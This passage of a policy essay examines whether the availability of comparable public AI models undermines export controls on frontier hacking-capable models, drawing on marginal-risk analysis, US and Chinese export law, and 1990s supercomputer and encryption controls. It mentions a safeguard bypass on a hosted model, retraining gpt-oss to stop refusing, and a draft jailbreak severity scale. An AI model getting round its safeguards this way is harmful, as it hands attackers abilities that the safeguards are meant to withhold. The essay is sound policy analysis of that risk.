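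Companies can also hold back their best models. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. Yet Moonshot's K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges about four and a half months after Mythos 5's release. Unless Anthropic missed something, Moonshot did this without copying Mythos directly, so keeping a model from the public seems to protect a lead less than one might hope.

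The lag for downloadable models would grow much faster if the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing their weights, and China has drafted controls on weights that could push them toward doing so. Moonshot and Z.ai would be no further behind the American companies than before, but outsiders could use their models only through a hosted service.

Several things could shorten the lag. Training will probably keep getting cheaper, and developers can increasingly use AI to build AI. According to Anthropic, SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and monitor its training runs. A leak or theft of a leading model's weights would eliminate the lag for whoever obtained them.

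On 4 June 2026, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said that open models might be only five to seven months behind the frontier. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that he expected them to match the cyber capabilities of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber within months. In July the forecast looked doubtful, because K3 was still well behind the leading American models. K3.1 Pro then matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges, and its weights were due between six and seven months after Mythos Preview appeared. Strait was right about attacking networks, but nobody has published the tests that would show whether he was also right about developing exploits.

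Forecasts of the frontier itself have been less accurate. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model kept the new estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than this trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

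When the frontier moves faster, a lag of the same length leaves a wider gap in ability. If the length of tasks that the best models can handle doubles every eight months, a model six months behind can handle tasks about 59% as long. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the figure is 41%. Open-weight models could therefore stay six months behind the best closed-weight models for years while the gap in ability keeps growing.

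## What does a publicly available model prove?

People who argue about a restriction on one AI model often cite another model that the public can already use. Some cite it to show what attackers can already do, or to estimate how much risk a new model would add. Others study it because they can't examine the internals of a closed-weight model, or use it to check a developer's claims about its own product. A public model can be good evidence for one of these purposes and poor evidence for another, depending largely on whether people can download it or only send it requests.

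### What attackers can already do

Criminals can use a publicly available model that is capable of breaking into corporate networks to do so if they can get it to carry out their requests, can afford to run it, and can tolerate its failure rate.

With a hosted model, the main doubt is about safeguards, since an ordinary customer may not get the help that a tester got with the filters off. But hosting doesn't necessarily make a model safe. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) points out that attackers and defenders both search for software flaws, and that it isn't clear whether a provider can reliably tell them apart.

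A hosted model can also disappear within hours, as Fable 5 did in June, while downloaded weights stay available. A correct description of what the public could do with Fable 5 on 11 June would have been wrong two days later.

Use of open-weight models can be monitored to some extent. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies that host these models for others know which ones they are running, so a developer might arrange some monitoring with them. This matters more for models as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which most users will probably run through a host. A determined attacker can still look for a careless host or rent hardware and run the model themselves.

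Price and reliability determine which attackers can use a model. At about $42 per successful attack on AISI's ranges, almost any criminal group that can set up K3.1 Pro can afford to use it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss before its release and estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. According to the paper, a well-resourced group could make that many attempts when searching public code on its own machines, but the number would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed inside a live system.

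It's hard to say how much harm attackers will do with a capability, even when they clearly have it. In autumn 2026 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. His evidence was that people had been able to download GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable, for over a month without much visible damage. A wave of critical software flaws then followed in late October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it.

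Real use is evidence that no benchmark provides, so the argument deserves some weight. But a month is a short time, and attacks often come to light late. It is also doubtful that GLM-5.3 fully matched Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's index put it level with the closed-weight frontier of mid-March to mid-April, a period that began before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Lambert's better point is that an attack needs more than a flaw. For example, the Firefox attack that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 works only if the victim visits a website the attacker has prepared.

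### Studying one model in place of another

Researchers outside the big companies often can't examine the model they are worried about, so they examine an open-weight one. Kapoor and colleagues explain that some research on security, safety and how models work internally is impossible without the weights. They add that companies regularly retire closed-weight models, so earlier experiments on them can't be repeated, and that filters hinder some legitimate studies. Epoch AI's Firefox work used an open-weight model. An ordinary customer could hardly have done the same study with Fable 5, because Anthropic tries to block exploit development on it.

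Researchers can study an open-weight model in place of a closed-weight one if the two are alike in whatever is being studied. Two models with similar scores on a hacking test can still refuse different requests or respond differently to further training. The open-weight model is also usually some months behind, so findings about it apply better to the last generation of closed-weight models than to the current one.

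Researchers sometimes aren't sure what they are testing. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how well the open-weight DeepSeek R1 would do if somebody improved its web browsing. They tested Perplexity's Deep Research, a hosted product that Perplexity had implied was based on R1, but they didn't know exactly how the company had modified the model.

### Checking a developer's claims

If a developer claims that only its model can do something, one clear success by a public model is enough to refute the claim. A failure proves much less, since better testing might have got the public model to succeed. A success can mislead too if the tester has already done the hardest part of the task, as Fort had when he showed small models the flawed functions.

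Open-weight models suit this purpose better than hosted ones because everybody can test the same file. A sceptic of Anthropic's June test could have downloaded Kimi K2.7 and tried to repeat the result, but without Anthropic's prompts, a failure would not have disproved it. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI could also have changed the model or its filters between tests.

### Marginal risk

In policy arguments, a public model most often serves as a baseline for the risk of a new one. The quantity at issue is marginal risk:

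marginal risk = risk with the new model − risk with the best existing alternative

Suppose criminals would break into 100 companies a year with today's best tools and 110 with a new model. The new model's marginal risk is ten break-ins a year, even if the criminals use it for all 110.

The best alternative to a new model depends on the user. An intelligence agency may already employ hackers who are better than any model, so a new model adds little. A small gang that can't run K3.1 Pro may have nothing better than a much weaker model or an ordinary scanning tool. A new model can also add risk without being more capable. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks at less than half the price, and nobody can cut off its users.

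In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues set out a method for estimating marginal risk. The analyst identifies a threat and who would carry it out, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open-weight models. The next steps are to look for evidence that such models increase the risk, ask how easily defences could adapt, and state the assumptions behind the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this method and found that six left out something important.

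They also applied it to two threats. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use models too. The second judgment is now badly out of date. At the time, they knew of no case in which attackers had automated the search with an open-weight model, and they assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools.

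In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, used the same idea in a report on whether to restrict open-weight models. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open-weight models than for closed-weight ones, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines and small models, and greater than the risk from weights that were already public. NTIA (2024) concluded that the government should monitor open-weight models but not mandate restrictions on them. According to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, it also recommended measuring the lag between closed and open models. AISI and CAISI have since measured this lag.

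Public weights are a sensible baseline because nobody can withdraw them. Hosted models are less secure as a baseline. A company might justify publishing its weights by pointing to an equally capable hosted model, whose provider could then tighten its filters or shut it down, leaving the new weights as the most dangerous option available.

NTIA was asking whether to restrict open-weight models when closed-weight ones already existed. Two years later, Anthropic argued against a restriction on a closed-weight model by citing other models, including an open-weight one. NTIA had warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. It also said that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model's weights may emerge only after its developer has published them.

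### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI tried to avoid the timing problem in 2025 by testing gpt-oss before publishing it. Developers of open-weight models had often reported only how frequently their models refused dangerous requests, which is weak evidence of what people can do after retraining them. Wallace and colleagues instead tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as a capable attacker could. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and could retrain the model but not build a similar one from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

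They compared these versions with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed-weight o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. Overall, the retrained versions did worse than o3. In biology they roughly matched or slightly beat the best open-weight models. In hacking, the extra training made little difference. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well as gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be small, and OpenAI released the weights that August.

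The researchers retrained gpt-oss but not the rival models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. That is the safer error, but they may also have underestimated how dangerous gpt-oss was in absolute terms. They noticed that it often stopped too soon on hacking tasks, and later work by Kang and colleagues suggests that making it continue could have raised its scores considerably.

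The baseline of open models changed during the study. SecureBio, a non-profit that ran some of the biology tests, finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, so neither model appears in its results. Outsiders can now test gpt-oss, but OpenAI kept the retrained versions private, so anyone who wants to check the worst-case result has to redo the training.

Wallace and colleagues were cautious about relying on marginal risk alone, warning that a series of open-weight releases could raise capabilities to a dangerous level without any single release standing out.

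### The creeping baseline

Suppose that each new release adds 10% to the risk, measured against the best model already available. Each developer can honestly say that its model makes little difference. But the increases compound, and after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times what it was at the start.

Evaluators might not notice a step of 10%. Some of the differences between gpt-oss and its rivals were within the margin of error, and Wallace and colleagues admit that such noise makes it hard to say whether two models are comparable. A company that treats "no significant difference" as "no added risk" can therefore take a real step upwards and fail to record it.

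A regulator can avoid the problem by measuring every release against the same starting point, or by setting an absolute limit. A rule might bar any release that takes the risk more than 50% above its level in a chosen year. In the example, the fourth release takes the risk to 46% above that level and passes. The fifth would take it to 61% above and fail, although it raises the risk by the same percentage as each earlier release.

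OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on which models need special safeguards, sets a relative threshold for biology and an absolute one for hacking. In biology, the High threshold depends on how much a model would help a novice, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the hacking threshold if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, whatever other models can do.

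The figure of 2.6 also depends on the assumption that defences do not improve. If defenders cut the risk by about 9% after each release, the risk would not rise. Once people can download a model that is over the limit, keeping a similar model off the market may protect nobody, but a rule with a fixed baseline would still forbid its release.

### When a rival releases a comparable model

OpenAI's framework says the company may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system at the High level, or the more serious Critical level, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause drew criticism when it came out (Fortune, 2025).

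The requirement to keep safeguards more protective than the rival's should stop two companies with the same clause from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because whichever has the weaker safeguards can't use the other to justify lowering them. The requirement constrains OpenAI much less if the rival has hardly any safeguards, as with K3.1 Pro, because almost anything OpenAI did would be more protective. If OpenAI decided that K3.1 Pro had reached the High level for hacking, the main remaining constraint would be OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk, measured against a baseline level of risk that Moonshot had just raised.

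The clause may be changed or dropped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026. OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds on 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* and rated Astra as its first model at the Critical level for hacking.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, allows a different kind of comparison. A developer can skip some of the code's evaluation work, such as bringing in independent testers, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must not score meaningfully higher on relevant tests or create new routes to harm, and the developer must know enough about the reference model to make the comparison.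 OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May that explains, among other things, how its practices fit the code.

The reference model must also have passed the code's full risk assessment, or have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, with no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A dangerous rival model therefore doesn't qualify just because people can already use it. OpenAI's clause is almost the opposite, because it applies only when a rival has released something dangerous without proper safeguards.

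### Scoring a jailbreak by what it adds

Anthropic uses public models as a baseline when it decides what Fable 5 should refuse. It wants the model's classifiers to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. It considers a search low-risk if other models could do it, although it still blocks many of these searches as a precaution. As public models improve, more searches will count as low-risk. But Anthropic aims to block the writing of exploits and malware regardless of what other models can do.

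Public models are also the baseline for "capability gain", the most important criterion in the jailbreak severity scale that Anthropic and its partners are drafting. In its first outline, on 30 June, Anthropic defined capability gain as how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. The other three criteria are how many kinds of attack the jailbreak works for, how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could get hold of the jailbreak.

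A fuller draft followed within days. It has five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Evaluators add up the scores on the four criteria to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a jailbreak has produced one especially dangerous flaw in widely used software. But a jailbreak with no capability gain automatically gets CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use. Unreliable output reduces the gain, because an attacker who has to sort good answers from bad ones is supplying expertise that the model lacks.

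Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the level drops, in Anthropic's words, "because the baseline moved".

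By Anthropic's account of the June bypass, the capability gain was zero, so the rating would have been CJS-0. If Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, as officials claimed, the rating would have been near the top. If both sides had agreed on the scale in advance, they would have known what to test, but that would not have settled which account was true. They might also have argued about what counts as "widely available". The draft refers to "publicly deployed" resources, and a hosted model can be publicly deployed and still block the task being tested.

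A jailbreak score based on existing tools will also fall as those tools improve. In June, a jailbreak that gave the public all of Mythos 5's ability to attack networks would have been a large gain over anything people could download. The gain would be much smaller now that anyone with the hardware can run K3.1 Pro. The lower score is sensible for deciding what Anthropic's engineers should fix first. But it could mislead a government worried about attacks on its networks, because the release of K3.1 Pro also made those attacks more likely.

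## How does export-control law treat a technology that others already have?

Exporters have complained for decades that their government stops them from selling things that foreigners can get elsewhere. American law addresses this complaint through a procedure called a foreign availability determination. If a comparable item is available abroad in large enough quantities, the Commerce Department is supposed to lift the control. The procedure dates from the Cold War and suits AI models poorly, but it is the part of the rules closest to the argument Anthropic made in June.

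### The foreign availability test

*Part 768*, the section of BIS's export regulations that sets out the procedure, lists four criteria that an item must meet for foreign availability to exist. The item must be available in fact, meaning that the country in question makes it or can get it from a third country. It must come from a non-US source, which is any supplier outside American jurisdiction. It must be available in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective. For "controlled countries", which include China and Russia, this means enough to meet the country's military needs. The item must also be of comparable quality, meaning that it has the characteristics given in the Commerce Control List, the official list of dual-use items, and is similar in function, performance and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control.

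At any time, anyone can file a claim that a controlled item is available abroad, supported by evidence such as sales receipts, foreign catalogues or an independent laboratory's comparison of the controlled and foreign items. A company that has just lost a licence application has 90 days to file a narrower claim asking BIS to approve that one export. Industry advisory committees can also certify that an item is available to a controlled country, and the Commerce Secretary can start an assessment without being asked. When an outsider files the claim, the Secretary has four months from the start of the assessment to decide.

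The President can keep a control in place despite a finding of foreign availability by declaring that national security would suffer without it. This override lasts six months, during which the US government must negotiate with the supplier's government to cut off the supply. The President can extend it by up to 12 months if the talks are making progress. If they fail, BIS has to remove the licence requirement for the countries concerned.

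The procedure is still in the regulations, and BIS displayed it as current on 26 June 2026, while the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were in place. But the text is badly out of date. It cites the Export Administration Act as its authority, although Congress repealed most of that law in 2018 and kept the old regulations in force through a savings clause. Six of the 25 countries it lists as controlled are now NATO members. BIS seldom uses the procedure, but in 2015 it accepted a claim by SEMI, a trade association, that China could already get comparable chipmaking plasma-etching machines from a Chinese manufacturer.

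Anthropic could have filed a claim in June, but BIS could plausibly have rejected it on two grounds. First, Part 768 applies only to controls imposed for "national security purposes". In the export regulations, "national security" is one of several official reasons for control, and BIS put its 2022 controls on AI chips under another, "regional stability". Lutnick's letter gave reasons that are national security concerns in the ordinary sense, but neither provision he cited requires an item to be controlled for that official reason. Second, comparable quality refers to characteristics in the Commerce Control List, and the June order wasn't based on any entry in that list.

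A company would also struggle to challenge such a rejection in court, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. Anthropic negotiated instead. The controls ended after 18 days, whereas the Secretary would have had four months to decide a claim.

### Would Mythos 5 pass?

As an illustration only, the table below applies the four criteria to Mythos 5's hacking abilities, with China as the destination. It does not account for doubts about whether the procedure applies at all, and BIS has published no determination about any AI model.

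| | June 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-US source | Moonshot AI and Z.ai | Moonshot AI |
| Available in fact | Yes: Kimi K2.7 and, from 16 June, GLM-5.2 | Yes: Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Comparable quality | No | Probably for attacking networks, unknown for developing exploits |
| Sufficient quantity | Irrelevant without comparable quality | Unlimited copies, limited hardware |

A claim of foreign availability would have failed in June. Of the eight models in Anthropic's replication test, only Kimi K2.7 came from a foreign source. Matching what the bypass had exposed would not have been enough, because Part 768 compares whole items, and Anthropic itself said that no model matched Mythos 5. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking at the time, was only about as good as Opus 4.6.

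By December the claim is much stronger. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's cyber ranges, and a government laboratory's comparison is better evidence than most exporters have. BIS could still object that nobody has published a test of K3.1 Pro on exploit development. It might also argue that Moonshot's success isn't really foreign, because the White House has accused the company of distilling Fable 5. Claimants are meant to say how much the foreign item relies on American technology. But the definition of a non-US source depends only on where the supplier is, so the second objection would probably fail.

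The criterion of sufficient quantity is hard to apply to software, because anyone with one copy can make more. The scarce resource is the hardware to run it. Each running copy of K3.1 Pro needs about 20 high-end chips, so an army that wanted to run thousands of copies at once would need tens of thousands of chips. A sensible assessment would therefore consider how much work China could get out of the model, which depends partly on how well separate American chip controls are working.

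The deadlines suit AI even less. If BIS had opened an assessment on 12 June, the Secretary's decision would have been due by 12 October, 12 days before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. The Secretary could have correctly found that nothing comparable existed abroad, but that finding would have been out of date within weeks. BIS can revisit a finding when it learns of new evidence, but is not required to.

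A presidential override could also last up to 18 months, which is at least two and a half times AISI's estimate of the lag. The negotiations meant to justify the delay would be pointless once a developer had published its weights.

### What Congress requires for emerging technologies

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which replaced the older law, treats availability abroad as a factor to weigh. In the Act's statement of policy, Congress recognised that unilateral US controls are generally less effective for items widely available from foreign sources, and said that unilateral controls should be limited to protecting specific American interests.

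The Act has a separate section on "emerging and foundational technologies", one of the two provisions that Lutnick cited in June. It requires the President to set up a process in which several departments identify technologies essential to national security. The departments must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread abroad. The process must include a public comment period.

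Officials have to consider these factors, but can impose a control even when they weigh against it. In June, the state of foreign development favoured Commerce's order, because Chinese open-weight models were still well behind Mythos 5. The effect on American development weighed against the order, since it locked Anthropic's foreign staff out of the models. The order's likely effect on the spread of hacking ability was very uncertain, because Moonshot was only five weeks from releasing K3.

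It isn't settled whether Commerce can impose interim controls first and consider the factors afterwards. If it can, the factors offer little protection against a short restriction like this one.

The State Department is then supposed to propose the control to the international groups that coordinate export rules. If a group hasn't adopted it after three years, long enough for several generations of AI models, American officials can consider whether the United States should keep the control on its own.

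### Why published weights fall outside the rules

Export regulations don't apply to technology or software that someone has "published", meaning made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough. Most open-weight models meet this definition, so people can send the weights abroad, or hand them to a foreign colleague, without a licence. The exclusion exists mainly to protect scientific publication and free speech, and it doesn't depend on how dangerous the information is.

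Export-control law can restrict a closed model more than an open one, which someone designing rules for AI from scratch would probably not choose. A company that keeps its weights private and screens every request may need a licence to serve foreigners. If it put the same weights on a public website, they would fall outside the regulations, on an ordinary reading, and anyone could use them without screening.

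The exclusion has limits. If a developer's terms forbid users from passing the weights on, the model may not count as published. A developer's unpublished training methods remain subject to the rules even when its weights are not. BIS has also made exceptions before. The regulations still cover some published encryption software and, since 2020, certain files posted online for making guns with a 3D printer.

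BIS could try to write a similar exception for model weights, though it would surely face a free-speech challenge. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

### The January 2025 rule on model weights

For a few months, the United States had a general rule for AI models. In January 2025, shortly before the Biden administration ended, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it concerned chips, but it also put model weights on the Commerce Control List for the first time. It required a licence to export the weights of closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries.

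Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need just under four months to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Few companies could afford that at the time. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

BIS excluded published weights from the rule, along with any closed-weight model less powerful than the best open-weight one. The second exclusion was in effect an automatic foreign availability test. A closed-weight model would drop out of the rule as soon as somebody published the weights of a more powerful one, without anyone having to file a claim or wait four months. The published model could be American or foreign, which makes sense when anyone in the world can download it. Similarly, under Part 768, once the Secretary lifts a control because of foreign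 availability, controls on similar but less sophisticated items must be lifted too.

It is hard to decide which of two models is more powerful. K3.1 Pro is about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks, but it may well be worse at other things. If BIS compared overall ability, it could keep restricting Mythos 5 because of a hacking ability that anyone can get by downloading K3.1 Pro. If it compared only hacking, it would also lift controls on whatever else Mythos 5 does better, including anything that might matter in biology.

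The rule never took full effect. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Thirteen months later, Commerce had no general rule on models that it was willing to apply, and it wrote to one company instead. The old rule would not have had the same effect, because it controlled model weights, while the June order also stopped foreigners from sending the model prompts.

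### China's Announcement No. 48

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so how long they stay downloadable depends partly on Chinese law. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them concerning AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The proposal was open for public comment until 15 November.

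One part, a registration requirement, took effect immediately and applies until the revised catalogue comes into force. An exporter must register before transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, or passing control of it to a foreign owner. The exporter must report the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but weren't complete on 16 October.

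Rong (2026) reports in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that the draft would restrict the core technology of any large model that uses at least 10^26 operations of computing, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable models. According to Rong, Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters, while DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but is in the top ten. The draft would also ban the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI.

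The top-ten threshold works very differently from a foreign availability test. A Chinese model in tenth place would be subject to control even if all nine better models were American. The ministry promises to take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced, according to CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). But Chinese officials would decide when a technology has reached that point, whereas under the American procedure an exporter can start the process, which has a deadline.

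The two countries now treat published models in much the same way. China's announcement excludes technology that is already in the public domain through open release or academic papers. Xie and Huang (2026), writing for the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report that the commerce ministry's spokesperson promised near-automatic licences for future open releases.

They differ most on hosted access. The same spokesperson said that serving foreigners through an API, an app or a website is not an export of the underlying technology. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad is an export, though an exporter that uses its own overseas cloud can get an automatic licence. A foreign customer could therefore keep querying a restricted Chinese model, but the developer would need a licence to install an unpublished version in that customer's data centre. The American order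 of June also barred foreigners from querying.

So far, the Chinese rules don't seem to have delayed open releases. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said in October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so Moonshot presumably also had to register before it published the weights in November. Still, officials could later refuse a licence that they now grant automatically, and registration gives them advance notice of releases. If the Chinese government decided that a model was too dangerous or too valuable to give away, it could legally stop the release, a power the US government currently lacks over its own developers.

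### Supercomputers

In the 1990s, American officials faced the same problem with fast computers. They restricted exports to keep other countries from using the computers to design weapons, but ordinary commercial machines kept getting faster. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the US government, proposed a way to choose the speed above which exports should be restricted.

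They described two limits for a control threshold. The lower limit is the performance of machines that are already so cheap, small and numerous that nobody can control where they go. The upper limit is the performance that important military uses require. A threshold below the lower limit burdens exporters without stopping anyone, while one above the upper limit lets through machines powerful enough for those military uses. If the lower limit rises past the upper one, no threshold avoids both problems.

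The study measured performance in Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second. It put the lower limit at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995 and projected that it would reach about 7,000 by 1997. Many important military uses needed about 7,000, and others needed 10,000 or more. The government then set the threshold for civilian buyers in about 50 countries, including China and Russia, at 7,000 Mtops, and had to raise it repeatedly.

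| Date of change | Threshold for civilian buyers (Mtops) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months on average. It rose partly because buyers could increasingly link ordinary computers into a cluster faster than any single computer they were allowed to import. In 1998 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the study behind the first increase offered too little evidence that computers at these levels were uncontrollable. It also found that nobody had properly assessed what the countries of concern would do with them.

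The two limits apply fairly well to AI. For hacking, the lower limit is whatever the best open-weight model can do. By December 2026, a control on Mythos 5's ability to attack networks would have been below that limit. A control on GPT-6 Astra, which completed a cyber range that K3.1 Pro couldn't, might still have protected some capability.

The upper limit is much harder to find for AI. American weapons laboratories knew roughly how much computing their own programmes used, but nobody has a comparable figure for how good at hacking a model must be before attacks become seriously worse. Performance is also harder to measure. An engineer could calculate a computer's Mtops from its specifications before it was sold, but a model's abilities have to be found by testing, and better ways of eliciting those abilities can raise its scores months later.

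Supercomputers were also physical goods. Each machine served one site and often needed the manufacturer's engineers to keep it running, so the seller kept some influence after delivery. In this respect, hosted models resemble those supercomputers more than downloadable models do.

### Encryption

Encryption software is a closer match, because people can copy it for free. For most of the 1990s, American companies could freely export only products with short keys, usually 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and by 1997 a university's computers could try them all. Each extra bit doubles the work. Companies abroad were meanwhile selling products with 128-bit keys, which nobody could break by trying every key.

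The software industry objected that strong encryption was already available abroad, but the government had rejected that argument in advance. When President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to Commerce in November 1996, he declared that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products were available. Part 768 still exempts those encryption products from mandatory foreign availability reviews. The policy had some logic, because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. Intelligence agencies benefit if that encryption is weak, even when a determined person can get something better.

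In 1999, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms (*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*). In January 2000, the U.S. government let companies export encryption of any key length to non-government customers in most countries after a one-time review, and made it much easier to publish source code.

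The survey was one of several reasons the government relaxed the controls. Bills to do so had wide support in Congress, a federal appeals court had ruled in 1999 that encryption source code was protected speech, and American companies were losing sales. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours, which made it hard to argue that keys of that length were secure enough for law-abiding users.

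Anthropic's list of eight models served the same purpose as the survey, but the survey was more convincing because it covered only foreign products, and anyone could check their key lengths and algorithms. Hacking ability has no generally accepted measure. The intelligence agencies' argument also applies less well to hacking models. Weak encryption was useful to the agencies because most people never looked for anything better, but a criminal who wants to break into networks will look for the model that does it best.

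Encryption also has far more potential suppliers than advanced AI does. A competent programmer could write a strong encryption program from a published description, and hundreds of companies did. In 2026 only a handful of developers can train a model that attacks networks as well as Mythos 5, and most are in the United States or China. The override in Part 768 requires negotiation with suppliers. By 1999 there was no prospect of persuading every encryption supplier to stop, but negotiation might still be possible for the next generation of AI models, whose weights nobody has published yet.

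## Does the same capability elsewhere defeat the case for restricting one model?

When a government restricts one AI model, the company that makes it will often object along these lines:

1. Other models already have the capability.
2. People who want to misuse it will switch to those models.
3. The restriction therefore adds cost but no safety.

The third step follows only if the first two are almost completely true. If a fifth of would-be attackers never find a good substitute, the restriction prevents some attacks, and we then have to judge whether it prevents enough to outweigh its drawbacks.

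### How well do the premises hold?

If Anthropic's tests are right, the first premise was true in June 2026 of the abilities that Amazon's bypass had exposed in Fable 5. It was false of Mythos 5 as a whole, because Anthropic itself said no other model was as good at finding and exploiting flaws. Lutnick's letter restricted both models, but the objection is much stronger for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5.

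The second premise assumes that switching to another model is easy. Someone seeking to misuse a model needs a substitute that succeeds often enough for the task, does not refuse the request, and is practical to run. Providers may monitor hosted models, and the best downloadable models need expensive hardware.

The people governments worry about most can overcome these obstacles more easily than others. An intelligence agency can rent the hardware and employ experts to make up for a weaker model. Anthropic reports that Z.ai's researchers moved to other models when Fable 5's safeguards frustrated their attempt to distill it. A determined attacker would probably do the same, while a small-time extortionist is more likely to give up. So even if only half of all misusers switch to another model, they may account for much more than half of the harm.

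### What is a delay worth?

Suppose a restriction only delays misusers until an equally good model appears. Let *m* be the harm per month that it would prevent if nobody switched, and *L* the number of months until the equal model is available. Let *s* be the share of misusers, weighted by the harm they do, who carry on in the meantime with whatever else they can get. Then

benefit = *m* × *L* × (1 − *s*)

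If the restriction costs *c* per month, it is worth having when its benefit exceeds *c* times the number of months it lasts. The numbers in these two cases are invented.

| | Capability already matched | Capability matched after five months |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly harm at stake (*m*) | $20 million | $20 million |
| Months until an equal substitute is in use (*L*) | 0.1 | 5 |
| Share who carry on meanwhile (*s*) | 0 | 0.4 |
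| Benefit | $2 million | $60 million |
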